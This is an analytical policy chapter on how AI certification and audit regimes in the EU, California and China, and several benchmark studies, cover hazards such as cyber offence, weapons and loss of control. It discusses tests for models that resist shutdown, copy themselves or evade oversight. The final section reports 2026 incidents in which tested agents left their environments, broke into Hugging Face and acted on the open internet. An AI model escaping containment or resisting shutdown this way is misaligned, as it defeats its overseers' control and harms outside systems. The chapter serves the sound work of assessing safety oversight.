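The chapter sets no date for revising its list of four risks. In an accompanying statement, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. Two years is a long time in AI, but a slow review would do less harm here than in a scheme with fixed tests, because the list is broad and the tests under it can change sooner. The AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage revision of such codes, particularly in light of emerging standards, but does not mention emerging hazards in the same way.

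In nine months of working with the AI Office, the chairs found that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI and working out what they meant for the Office. They recommended a unit of technical experts to do this. An open standard depends heavily on such experts, because an official who does not know the best current tests will find it hard to reject a provider's claim to be using them.

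### California lets auditors propose the tests

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to write, implement and publish their own safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says the state trusts developers to design suitable practices because they have much of the technical expertise, but it gives public bodies powers to verify what developers claim. According to the paper, the law is also meant to produce evidence for better rules later, because AI changes so fast that early rules could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave the public exposed.

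According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 has already inspired similar legislative frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315). Under any law of this type, an outside auditor can check fairly easily whether a company kept the commitments in its framework, but it is harder to object that the framework should have contained different ones. A company whose framework includes no test for escaping agents can pass an honest audit without running one.

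Under California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs) in recognition of their expertise in assessing AI risks. Companies do not have to hire an IVO. The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not name any hazards for IVOs to assess.

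#### What an applicant has to show

Section 8898.1, which contains the new law's main rules, requires an applicant to submit its qualifications and the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The agency must at least consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable metrics, has enough technical expertise, and is independent of the companies it assesses. The law does not require the agency to consider whether the proposed tests cover any particular risk. Under the statute, a firm that measures bias in hiring software or one that measures hacking ability could qualify without a test for escaping agents.

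As with ISO/IEC 42001, this delegation allows an assessment to cover a new hazard immediately or omit it, but here the auditor chooses the risks instead of the company being assessed. This is some improvement, because an auditor with several clients will probably hear of more hazards than any one client.

The criteria also concern an AI system or model "in operation". The law does not define the phrase, and it is unclear whether that includes a model that its developer is still testing. If it doesn't, the criteria could leave out the kind of incident the governor cited.

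The legislature had considered a more demanding arrangement. Under an earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly analysis, a state commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". The advanced standard had to include criteria for assessing a system's safety, security and robustness, and the reasonably foreseeable risks of developing and deploying it. Legislators removed the commission and both standards on 24 August 2026. BSA, a software-industry association, welcomed the removal in a letter that still objected to other parts of the bill. To write the criteria, the commission would have had to work out what the foreseeable risks were, which the enacted law allows the agency to do but does not require.

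#### Revision, alignment and reuse

Under section 8898.1(f), the agency must review its requirements and criteria regularly, though no interval is fixed. It must revise them "as appropriate" to reflect changes in state law, technological developments, widely recognised industry standards and emerging best practices. The list does not include incidents, although the agency could reasonably treat a model's new ability to break out of a test environment as a technological development.

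A more serious limitation is that (f) applies to the agency's criteria for auditors, not to the benchmarks, which are in each auditor's application. An IVO has no deadline for replacing old benchmarks. If it does change them, it must include the change in its annual report, and the first report comes no sooner than 12 months after designation.

The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation. They must account for six kinds of problem, including conflicts of interest, misleading applications and lapses in cybersecurity. The six don't include relying on an outdated test, so to act on it, the agency would have to treat it as a failure to follow appropriate standards or as conduct that calls the IVO's competence into question.

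Two further subdivisions favour existing standards and audits. Under (g), the agency should align its procedures and criteria with existing audit and assurance standards, so that results are consistent and comparable. Under (h), it should avoid duplicate work by accepting earlier reports and audits that companies obtained to satisfy substantially similar requirements, if those documents also satisfy section 8898.1. A legal summary on Mondaq lists ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and SOC 2 (a type of report on a company's internal controls) as examples of earlier work that could count. It adds that reuse would not be automatic and would need a gap analysis comparing what the earlier audit covered with what the new rules require.

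Suppose a developer obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in early 2026, when its risk register did not include escaping agents, and presents that audit to an IVO in 2027. A gap analysis then compares the audit with the agency's criteria. The analysis will reveal the omission only if those criteria include loss of control. Otherwise it will find no gap, and the company can reuse an audit that did not cover the hazard.

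On a strict reading, the duty to review is firmer than the two preferences for existing work, since (g) and (h) apply only "to the extent practicable". In practice, the agency may well find the preferences easier to follow, because officials can adopt an existing standard, while someone must first write one for a new hazard.

That person could come from the working groups that the agency must convene, which have to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must report the groups' findings to the Legislature. It also has to publish its own criteria, but not the benchmarks that applicants propose. Outsiders will learn about those benchmarks mainly from summaries in the IVOs' annual reports. An IVO may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security from its report.

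It is too early to know how the agency will use its discretion. An executive order told officials to speed up the work (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026), and the criteria are now due by May 2027. The criteria could still include the hazards that the statute leaves out.

#### AB 1405 and audits of legal compliance

AB 1405, signed on the same day as SB 813, prohibits anyone in California from offering, selling or conducting a "covered" AI audit without registering, starting in January 2029. According to Mondaq, a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Other statutes therefore determine what the auditor examines. At a large frontier developer, these would probably include SB 53, so the auditor would check the developer against the framework it wrote for itself.

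To register, an auditor has to submit a standard operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those from ISO and NIST. This requirement should exclude some careless firms. It also gives auditors another reason to focus on hazards that have a standard.

The rules for audit reports are more promising because they require each report to state the audit's scope and limitations, its results, any deficiencies and the steps needed to correct them, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. A hospital or investor who reads the report carefully could at least find out whether the auditor examined loss of control, which buyers have to ask about with many of the voluntary certificates.

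#### The recommendations of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which it prepared with the state's emergency-services office and four outside experts. It recommends that the state set mandatory standards for safety, security and transparency. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn these standards into testing procedures, assess developers of advanced models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. The proposal came less than three months after the legislature deleted state-written standards, and it would restore them and make assessment mandatory.

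The recommendations are also much more specific about hazards. Developers would need a plan for shutting down their models in an emergency. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, reports that they would have to test how the shutdown plan might fail, for example because the model resists, copies itself elsewhere, or leaves an opening for outsiders to reach the controls. They would also have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one. Wiblin is campaigning for the recommendations, so his support is not independent evidence of their merits. But as he describes them, they are the closest California has come to requiring a test for the hazard in the governor's press release.

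Incidents could also lead to new criteria through a process that subdivision (f) lacks. After each emergency shutdown order, the emergency-services office would investigate, identify lessons and update the state's safety guidance. This would happen only after an event serious enough for officials to stop a model. The wider duty to report incidents could warn officials earlier, but someone would still have to turn those reports into tests.

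Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that the report covers only catastrophic risk and leaves out automated discrimination, job loss and threats to children's safety and mental health. Its coauthors argue that a system of credentialed auditors will later make it easier to test for other harms. That is plausible for rules on auditors' independence and access to models, but less so for the tests themselves, because someone who knows how to attack a model's containment may not know how to examine a hiring tool.

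The state's standards would refer to national and international ones, so existing documents would keep some influence here too. Wiblin notes that the report also cites Guidelight AI Standards, an outside group that has drafted possible standards for frontier companies. A state that started from a draft could set its own baseline sooner.

None of these recommendations is binding without legislation, and legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act. Wiblin points out that when Becerra welcomed the report, he mentioned standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but not the proposed cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI systems doing AI research. Some of the listed hazards could therefore be dropped before anyone writes tests for them.

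#### The White House accord

Federal policy has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies agreed to internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is not legally enforceable, and it lists hazards but no tests. An auditor therefore has to take test methods and pass marks from elsewhere, most conveniently from the company's own safety framework.

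### China prescribes the risks and the pass mark

China's rules for generative AI come closest to an ordinary product test. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the technical document TC260-003 in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect in November 2025. Before offering a chatbot or similar service to the public, companies assess it against these requirements when they register it with the authorities.

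An annex lists 31 risks in five groups, and the provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers them all.

| Group | Number of risks | Minimum questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values", such as subversion or promotion of terrorism | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property | 5 | 20 |
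| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in services that need high reliability | 2 | 20 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider decides how to distribute at least 870 more. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. They use separate questions to check that the service refuses at least 95% of the requests it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

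These figures make results easier to compare than under the European or Californian rules, and a provider cannot skip a listed risk because it considers the risk unimportant. The comparison is still imperfect because providers write their own questions and may carry out the assessment themselves, so one company's question bank can be much easier than another's.

When a listed risk takes a new form, such as a new way to extract private information, a provider can write new questions to cover it. But an agent that escapes from its testing environment does not fit any of the 31 risks, which mostly concern what a service writes. To cover a hazard outside the list like this one, the committee would have to add a risk, and probably a different kind of test, because a bank of questions is a poor test of what an agent does with its tools.

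TC260 was aware of such hazards in 2024. In the general provisions of TC260-003, it told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. Another part of the document set criteria for other hazards, but there was no test for any of these capabilities.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, an official account of AI risks and possible responses, was first published in September 2024 and updated in September 2025. Version 2.0 gives loss of control more prominence and also covers the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The national standard took effect two months later with 31 risks, the same number as in 2024.

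Most of this gap was there from the beginning. TC260-003 warned about severe hazards that its own test did not cover, and the first version of the Framework had already named both weapons and loss of control. Version 2.0 mainly raised the importance of hazards that were already missing from the criteria, so counting untested priorities would understate how much the mismatch now matters.

The narrower test can reasonably be defended, because the standard sets basic requirements for services that the public uses, and the authorities can examine severe capabilities by other means. The standard also covers its sponsor's older priorities thoroughly. It requires at least 50 questions for each of the eight risks in the group that includes political content.

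## How well existing tests cover the stated risks

The EU's Code of Practice names risks but, unlike China's standard, does not specify the tests for them. A provider has to find its own tests for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm. The obvious candidates are the benchmarks that developers already run and publish. If those cover the four risks, a provider or certifier can build its criteria from them with little extra work. If they do not, someone has to write new tests or get access to private ones.

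In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this coverage one question at a time. Their figures changed between versions, and those below come from version 2, dated 8 August 2025.

### What Bench-2-CoP counted

The researchers went through the public documentation of five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google) and listed 23 benchmarks. They kept five and added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether a newer test did better. The six contain 194,955 questions:

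- MMLU, 115,700 exam-style questions in 57 subjects;
- BBQ, 58,492 questions designed to reveal social bias;
- CommonsenseQA, 10,962 questions that need everyday reasoning;
- Big Bench Hard, 6,511 questions from tasks that earlier models found difficult;
- Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 very hard questions written by experts;
- TruthfulQA, 790 questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods.

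The Code lists characteristics of a model that can lead to severe harm. Prandi and colleagues worked with 13 capabilities (what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack) and nine propensities (what it tends to do, such as make things up). They used a language model to match the questions to these 22 categories. To choose the model, experts labelled 597 sample questions by hand and compared three models' labels with their own. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels matched best, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) Gemini then labelled the whole collection, with more than one label allowed per question.

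On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions received the label for hallucination and 31.2% the label for unreliable performance. These averages give every benchmark the same weight, so TruthfulQA's 790 questions count as much as MMLU's 115,700. A question could receive more than one label, so the averages for all 22 categories add up to about 136%. Of all the questions in the collection, 53.7% carried the hallucination label and 28.9% the label for discriminatory bias.

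Five questions were on autonomy, 17 on CBRN capabilities and 31 on offensive cyber capabilities. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research autonomously.

The Code does not specify which characteristics contribute to which of its four risks, so the researchers drew those links themselves.

| Risk in the Code | Share of all questions | Where most of that share comes from | Questions on the most directly relevant capabilities |
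|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | Hallucination and bias | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 1.7% | Tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and lawlessness | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | Lawlessness | 31 |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | Misalignment with human values | 5 on autonomy; none on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

The last column is more informative than the second, where the 88.2% for manipulation includes history questions, even though a model that gets one wrong has not tried to manipulate anybody. Without hallucination, bias and the other loosely related categories, only about 0.3% of the questions cover manipulation, so it is as neglected as the other risks. The 0.4% for loss of control is also too high. It consists almost entirely of 813 questions on misalignment. The researchers found that most of these test knowledge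 of ethical theories from MMLU's philosophy exams, and a model with that knowledge could still disable its monitoring.

### How reliable the labels are

The check against human labels is weaker evidence for the rare categories than for the common ones. A random sample of 597 questions would usually contain none of the 31 on offensive cyber capabilities, so the agreement scores mostly reflect how well Gemini recognised common categories such as hallucination and bias. Gemini also missed about a quarter of the capability labels that the experts assigned.

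Some of the labels look wrong. Gemini labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number as testing hallucination, although the exam consists mostly of academic questions in subjects such as mathematics. The researchers conclude that the exam's designers made harmful use a high priority, but Gemini more likely gave the same set of labels to most of the exam. This matters because these questions supply more than half of the CBRN share in the table.

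The figure of 115,700 questions for MMLU probably includes the practice material distributed with it, since the exam that developers usually report has about 14,000. If so, the percentages for the whole collection partly describe questions that nobody uses to evaluate a finished model.

The zeros are still believable. A multiple-choice exam gives a model no supervisor to deceive and no server to copy itself to, so even a careful human reader would be unlikely to find a question that tests either behaviour. The researchers argue that their main findings would hold even with a fair amount of labelling error, and that seems right for these six benchmarks.

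### What the six benchmarks leave out

The paper's conclusion that developers are "flying blind" is a much bigger step. The researchers chose general and older safety benchmarks and left out specialised tests of dangerous capabilities. Their list of 23 includes SecureBio, which concerns biological risks and which they found in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation. They excluded it even though their main criterion was whether a benchmark could assess the characteristics in the Code. They also excluded SWE-Bench, in which a model has to repair real software, and other coding tests. The count of 17 CBRN questions therefore partly reflects which benchmarks they chose.

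Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers commission specialised and often confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR and Apollo. But they say they meant to study the evidence developers commonly publish, and that confidential tests are not part of public accountability. This is a fair defence of a claim limited to published evidence. An outsider with only these six benchmarks would learn almost nothing about loss of control.

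Question counts are also a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. The paper calls the small categories "statistically insignificant", but a set of 31 questions gives a rough estimate of a model's ability, with a margin of about 18 percentage points either way if the model answers half correctly. Adding 100,000 questions on hallucination would not change that margin. For some hazards, a handful of long tasks provides better evidence than any number of exam questions. If an agent leaves its test environment when given a realistic chance, evaluators have learned something they could not have learned from MMLU.

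A study of a single date also cannot show that the mismatch between the benchmarks and the Code has grown. The researchers describe benchmarks as reacting to the failures of earlier models, which is plausible, since MMLU, BBQ and TruthfulQA are all several years older than the Code. But that means the mismatch already existed when the Code appeared. To show growth since then, someone would have to repeat the count, using the same labels, on the benchmarks that developers report in 2026.

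China has updated its list of priorities. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), version 3.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework appeared in September 2026 with a dedicated part on the risks of agents. If the national standard still covers the same 31 risks as in November 2025, the gap between it and the framework has widened.

### A simple mismatch score

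Anyone who repeats the count will need a way to compare the results. One simple measure takes the share of a regime's priorities that each hazard represents (*p*) and the share of its tests that address the hazard (*t*), and adds up the differences:

mismatch = ½ × Σ |*p* − *t*|

The sum includes a category for tests that address none of the priorities. A score of 0 means that the tests are distributed exactly as the priorities are, and 1 means that the two do not overlap. The total is halved because each misplaced test counts twice, once as an excess in one category and once as a shortfall in another.

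In a hypothetical example, a regime gives the Code's four risks equal weight, but most of its tests don't address any of them.

| Hazard | Share of priorities | Share of tests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 25% | 10% | 15 |
| Cyber offence | 25% | 20% | 5 |
| CBRN | 25% | 0% | 25 |
| Loss of control | 25% | 0% | 25 |
| Other matters | 0% | 70% | 70 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 140 |

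Half of 140 percentage points is 70, so the mismatch is 0.70. The regime would have to move 70% of its testing to match its priorities.

The regime can easily lower its mismatch score without covering the stated risks any better. Suppose it deletes every test that doesn't address one of those risks and adds none. Manipulation then makes up a third of the remaining tests and cyber offence two thirds, so the mismatch falls from 0.70 to 0.50. The regime still has no tests for weapons or loss of control, and it has lost whatever information the deleted tests provided.

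The mismatch score also depends heavily on how an analyst classifies the tests. With equal weights for the four risks, the shares in Bench-2-CoP's own mapping give a score of about 0.72. If only the 642 questions on manipulation, persuasion and deception count towards manipulation, the score rises to about 0.97. Like a simple count of coverage, the score does not account for the quality of the tests or the severity of the harms, and equal weights are a political choice. It is most useful for tracking one regime over time, provided the analyst keeps the categories and weights fixed.

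### Compliance checks made from existing benchmarks

To build COMPL-AI, ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI translated the AI Act's general requirements into technical ones and assembled 27 existing benchmarks to check them. They released the framework for free while the Code of Practice was still being drafted and offered it to the drafters as a starting point. It would be unfair to fault COMPL-AI for missing a list of four risks that was not yet final.

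DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, reports the results by principle. Every model scored at least 0.99 out of 1 for privacy and data governance, and at least 0.96 for social and environmental well-being. Several did much worse on fairness and on security against attacks. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus shared the highest overall score, 0.89, although both lost marks for transparency because their developers had not disclosed the training data. (The summary warns that the overall scores in COMPL-AI's reports do not match those in its paper.)

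These results are more useful when read one principle at a time. A score of 0.89 averages a model's answers with its developer's disclosures, so a buyer cannot tell from it whether the weakness is bias or incomplete disclosure. The near-perfect privacy scores might mean that all the models protect personal data well or that the tests were too easy, and it would take a harder privacy test to find out which.

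EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) ranks 17 models "in conformity with the EU AI Act" on four criteria: adherence to human-rights principles, endorsement of democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of socially harmful actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads with an A and a score of 81, though EuroSafeAI labels the data preliminary. The criteria are worth measuring, but none explicitly covers cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. A reader who sees "safe" and "EU AI Act" beside a letter grade could reasonably assume that the models had been tested for these risks.

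### Two reports for the European Commission

The Commission's Joint Research Centre published two studies by outside experts in 2025, one on capability benchmarks and one on safety benchmarks. Neither represents the Commission's position.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, address a preliminary question, namely which models are capable enough to count among the most advanced. Under the AI Act, a model with such "high-impact capabilities" falls under the systemic-risk duties. They propose six existing benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA-diamond, the hardest level of MATH, HumanEval, and small subsets of SWE-Bench and MLE-Bench. To combine the results they use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum along which models differ most. With the first four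 benchmarks and more than 30 models, they get:

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Using OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example of a borderline model puts the threshold at 0.99. A model that scored 70%, 50%, 60% and 90% on the four benchmarks would get about 1.37 and count as having high-impact capabilities. To save money, a developer could stop testing early if its model scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro.

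General benchmarks work well for helping the AI Office decide whom to regulate, but they don't measure whether a model can help build a weapon. Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that are generally accepted, public and cheap to run. As rough signs of acceptance, they suggest 100 citations, use by the companies themselves, and a focus on general capabilities instead of specific failures. Their rough cost limit is $1,000 or three days' work. They recognise that such indicators can be arbitrary and recommend reviewing the benchmarks and thresholds every six months. The criteria would cause trouble if a certifier used them for a safety scheme, because a new test for escaping agents could fail all of them.

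Their list also weakens one of Bench-2-CoP's findings of zero coverage. MLE-Bench, which OpenAI published in 2024, tests whether an agent can do machine-learning engineering, an important part of AI research. So a public benchmark for something close to autonomous AI research already existed when Prandi and colleagues found none among the six they examined.

The companion report, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), looks at tests of the risks themselves. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations on subjects from bias to power-seeking, and warns that many are very narrow and that many contain questions written by models, which can be unreliable. He describes cybersecurity as quite a mature field. Meta's CyberSecEval, for example, includes tests of offensive skills, autonomous attacks and susceptibility to hidden instructions. He reports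 several efforts under way on CBRN and considers tests of manipulation to be at an early stage.

Vanschoren's ranking is almost the reverse of Bench-2-CoP's, in which manipulation has by far the best coverage and cyber offence has hardly any. Vanschoren's is more convincing because he looked at tests made for each risk, while Bench-2-CoP's depends on counting hallucination as manipulation and leaving out the specialised cyber benchmarks.

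Vanschoren proposes that regulators use safety benchmarks as well as capability to decide which models pose systemic risk. He argues that a model below the frontier can still be unusually likely to help with a cyberattack, and that a general capability score would not reveal this. But to limit costs, he would run the more rigorous safety tests only on models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. A weaker model sold for ordinary purposes could therefore miss those tests, even though it may be the kind of model he is worried about.

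### Official guidance begins with automated tests

Ten governments and authorities, including the EU, Britain, the United States and Singapore, cooperate on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Best Practice*. *Best Practice* covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, and tests already built by others.

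The advice is good within those limits, and a certifier that followed it would avoid many bad measurements. Evaluators should define what they want to measure before picking a benchmark, read some of its questions, and check whether the best models already score too high for the results to be useful. They should adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another.

The exclusions matter more for coverage. The guidance leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, most issues specific to agents, assessments that need expert judges, tests of propensities, and human uplift studies. These are some of the most informative methods for assessing the Code's four risks. An automated quiz can test what a model knows about viruses, but finding out whether it helps a novice make one requires a study with people. Loss of control depends mostly on what agents do and tend to do, which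 the exclusions on agents and propensities leave largely untested.

The network's guidance justifies the choice on the grounds that new testing firms will probably run automated evaluations first. It refers readers elsewhere for agents and uplift studies. It also warns that evaluators who decide to automate may drift towards whatever a machine can score and end up measuring a substitute for what they care about. The network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

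Much of the document builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft introduced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released the draft for comment in January 2026. It covers agents as well as language models, but is also limited to automated benchmarks. CAISI acknowledges that these cannot meet every objective and recommends them mainly for organisations short of time, expertise or money. One response, *NIST benchmark reliability*, quotes the draft as focusing on what models are capable of and urges NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective. An agent that completes a task nine times and deletes the files on the tenth would still count as capable.

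NIST has since also worked on the opposite approach. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method that helps organisations design their own assessments, including for AI agents, instead of relying on standard tests. It could suit a hospital with an unusual system and the time and money to design its own assessment. Its flexibility is a drawback for certification, because the results are hard to compare.

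Official guidance tends to spread into contracts and accreditation criteria, and a laboratory looking for an approved method in late 2026 will find more guidance on using question sets than on testing whether agents can escape. This is a reason to publish the next document soon, though it isn't evidence that the institutes consider agents less important.

### Tests that outsiders rarely see

The same institutes and the leading developers test for severe hazards, but counts of public questions do not include these tests. The World Internet Conference cites the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, which classify risks partly by capability thresholds. A company needs a specific test for cyberattacks or biological weapons to find out whether a model has reached the threshold for that danger. CAISI evaluates frontier models in partnership with leading American developers.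 AISI has found that models succeed at more hacking tasks when evaluators give them more compute, so a test run with little compute can underestimate the hazard.

METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take humans. This gives much better evidence about autonomy than Bench-2-CoP's five questions, though a long task isn't necessarily dangerous. METR cautions that estimates beyond 16 hours are highly uncertain.

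Some of this secrecy is sensible. AISI summarises its Canadian counterpart's argument that evaluators should explain their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as datasets on weapons or cyberattacks and details of successful jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). Publishing this material could help attackers, and test questions could end up in the next model's training data.

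So existing tests cover the Code's risks better than public benchmarks suggest, but outsiders cannot measure how much better. This lack of outside visibility is tolerable under the Code because a provider reports its evaluations to the AI Office, which can ask for more. It is a serious problem for a commercial certifier, because a laboratory cannot include a test it has never seen in its scope of accreditation. A buyer who reads that "extensive internal evaluations" found no cause for concern also has to trust the company that ran them.

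### The case for keeping older tests

Tests of bias and false statements are still useful. They look misplaced in Bench-2-CoP because the researchers compared them with the Code, which applies to only a few companies. A regime for medical chatbots could devote 61.6% of its questions to hallucination and closely match its priorities. An invented dose is much more likely to harm Larkfield's patients than a chatbot that copies itself to another server.

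Some recent assessments of priorities support this view. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference judged that the most pressing risks were criminal misuse, damage to the reliability of information, and failures in critical systems, all of which have already caused considerable harm. It said the conditions for catastrophic risks are not well enough understood, but still recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before release. Its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which have a commercial interest, but the examples are real. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, for example, a deepfake video falsely announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn.

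The example also exposes a weakness in the argument, because TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats falsehoods when asked a question, not whether it will help make a fake video of a politician. A scheme that keeps the old benchmark because "misinformation still matters" may miss this new form of the hazard. Most of the hallucination questions in Bench-2-CoP are even weaker tests, because they come from MMLU, where a wrong answer may only show that the model didn't know the right one.

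Bias has the same problem. BBQ supplies 96.4% of the questions on bias in the six benchmarks. It is careful, but covers nine protected characteristics from a mainly Western point of view. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), signed by 18 American civil-society groups, describes a more specific evaluation, in which the alliance asked several language models to recommend houses to potential buyers. It examined whether the models created or amplified racial bias and steering, the practice of guiding people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. The letter gives no figures for how often this happened. The alliance says steering by AI has gone largely unmeasured because current benchmarks were not designed to detect the kinds of discrimination AI can produce in regulated fields such as housing.

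The National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns against discrimination, wants NIST to make tests for discrimination an explicit part of evaluations in fields such as housing, lending and employment, and to support new benchmarks for them. It is asking for better tests of an old hazard. If a scheme owner cut bias from the criteria to make room for loss of control, groups like the Alliance would have even less evidence than they have now. Keeping the bias benchmark BBQ without adding better tests would not help them much either.

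Better tests of old hazards also need maintenance. The alliance used a language model to grade the answers, but people still had to read the raw data to catch invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The alliance warns that the company supplying the grading model may withdraw it at any time, which would break the evaluation even if the housing market and the law had not changed.

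## How long a new hazard takes to enter the criteria

Better tests take time to write, and a finished test still has to pass through several organisations before it affects a certificate. Six things usually have to happen:

1. Somebody shows the hazard, in an experiment or an accident.
2. An authority, such as a government agency or a scheme's sponsor, names it as a risk.
3. Researchers build and validate a test.
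4. A standards committee or scheme owner adds the test to the criteria.
5. Accreditation bodies find testers competent to run it.
6. Holders of existing certificates renew them under the new criteria.

Some of these steps can happen at the same time or in a different order. The lag ends when the criterion takes effect, but a buyer may wait longer for an accredited tester to apply it to a particular product.

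### How long the stages take

Standards committees are designed to seek agreement among many countries and companies, which makes them slow. ISO says a new standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. The committee then reviews the standard every five years but does not have to change it.

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people's skills, lasted about 14 years, until ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026) replaced it in March. It should have come up for review at least twice in that time. The new edition adds a clause on using AI in certification, for example to mark exams, but it doesn't cover tests of AI products.

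Certifiers did not have to adopt the new edition as soon as it was published. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body, will start assessing the certifiers it already accredits against the new edition in October 2027, and they have until 31 March 2029 to complete the change. A certifier could therefore still be working under the old rules almost 17 years after those rules were published. Melconian (2026) argues in *ISO/IEC 17024:2026* that certifiers need much of this time, because assessors will want records of how they monitored their AI over months of use. His company sells AI systems to such certifiers, which gives him a reason to tell them to start early, but records covering months of use do take months to collect.

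A smaller group of organisations can also take years. Germany's TÜV organisations, which inspect products from cars to lifts, founded a joint AI laboratory in 2023. According to mobiFlip's *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, they will offer joint AI certificates from 2027, after a pilot whose participants included a software company and a state police force. The TÜV organisations are using the pilot's results to finish the criteria.

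The time needed to accredit certifiers varies. BSI obtained UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 almost two years after the standard was published. Sensiba claims to have obtained accreditation for the same standard after only eight months, but it also dates this to 2025, at least a year after the standard appeared. AIUC-1 went from provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026 to full accreditation by 4 November.

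If a hazard needed a new ISO standard, the process could take seven to eight years by these figures, with three for the standard, one or two for accreditation and up to three for renewing existing certificates. This is close to a worst case, because accreditation bodies can run pilots while a committee is still working, and a scheme owner can require holders to meet a new criterion before their certificates expire. The total leaves out the time needed to build the test, for which there is no comparable record.

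### AI agents outside their test environments

The incidents of 2026 allow us to follow one hazard through these stages. Between 9 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID*. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. Britain's AISI disclosed that agents had exceeded their remit and acted on the open internet in 10 of 122 runs.

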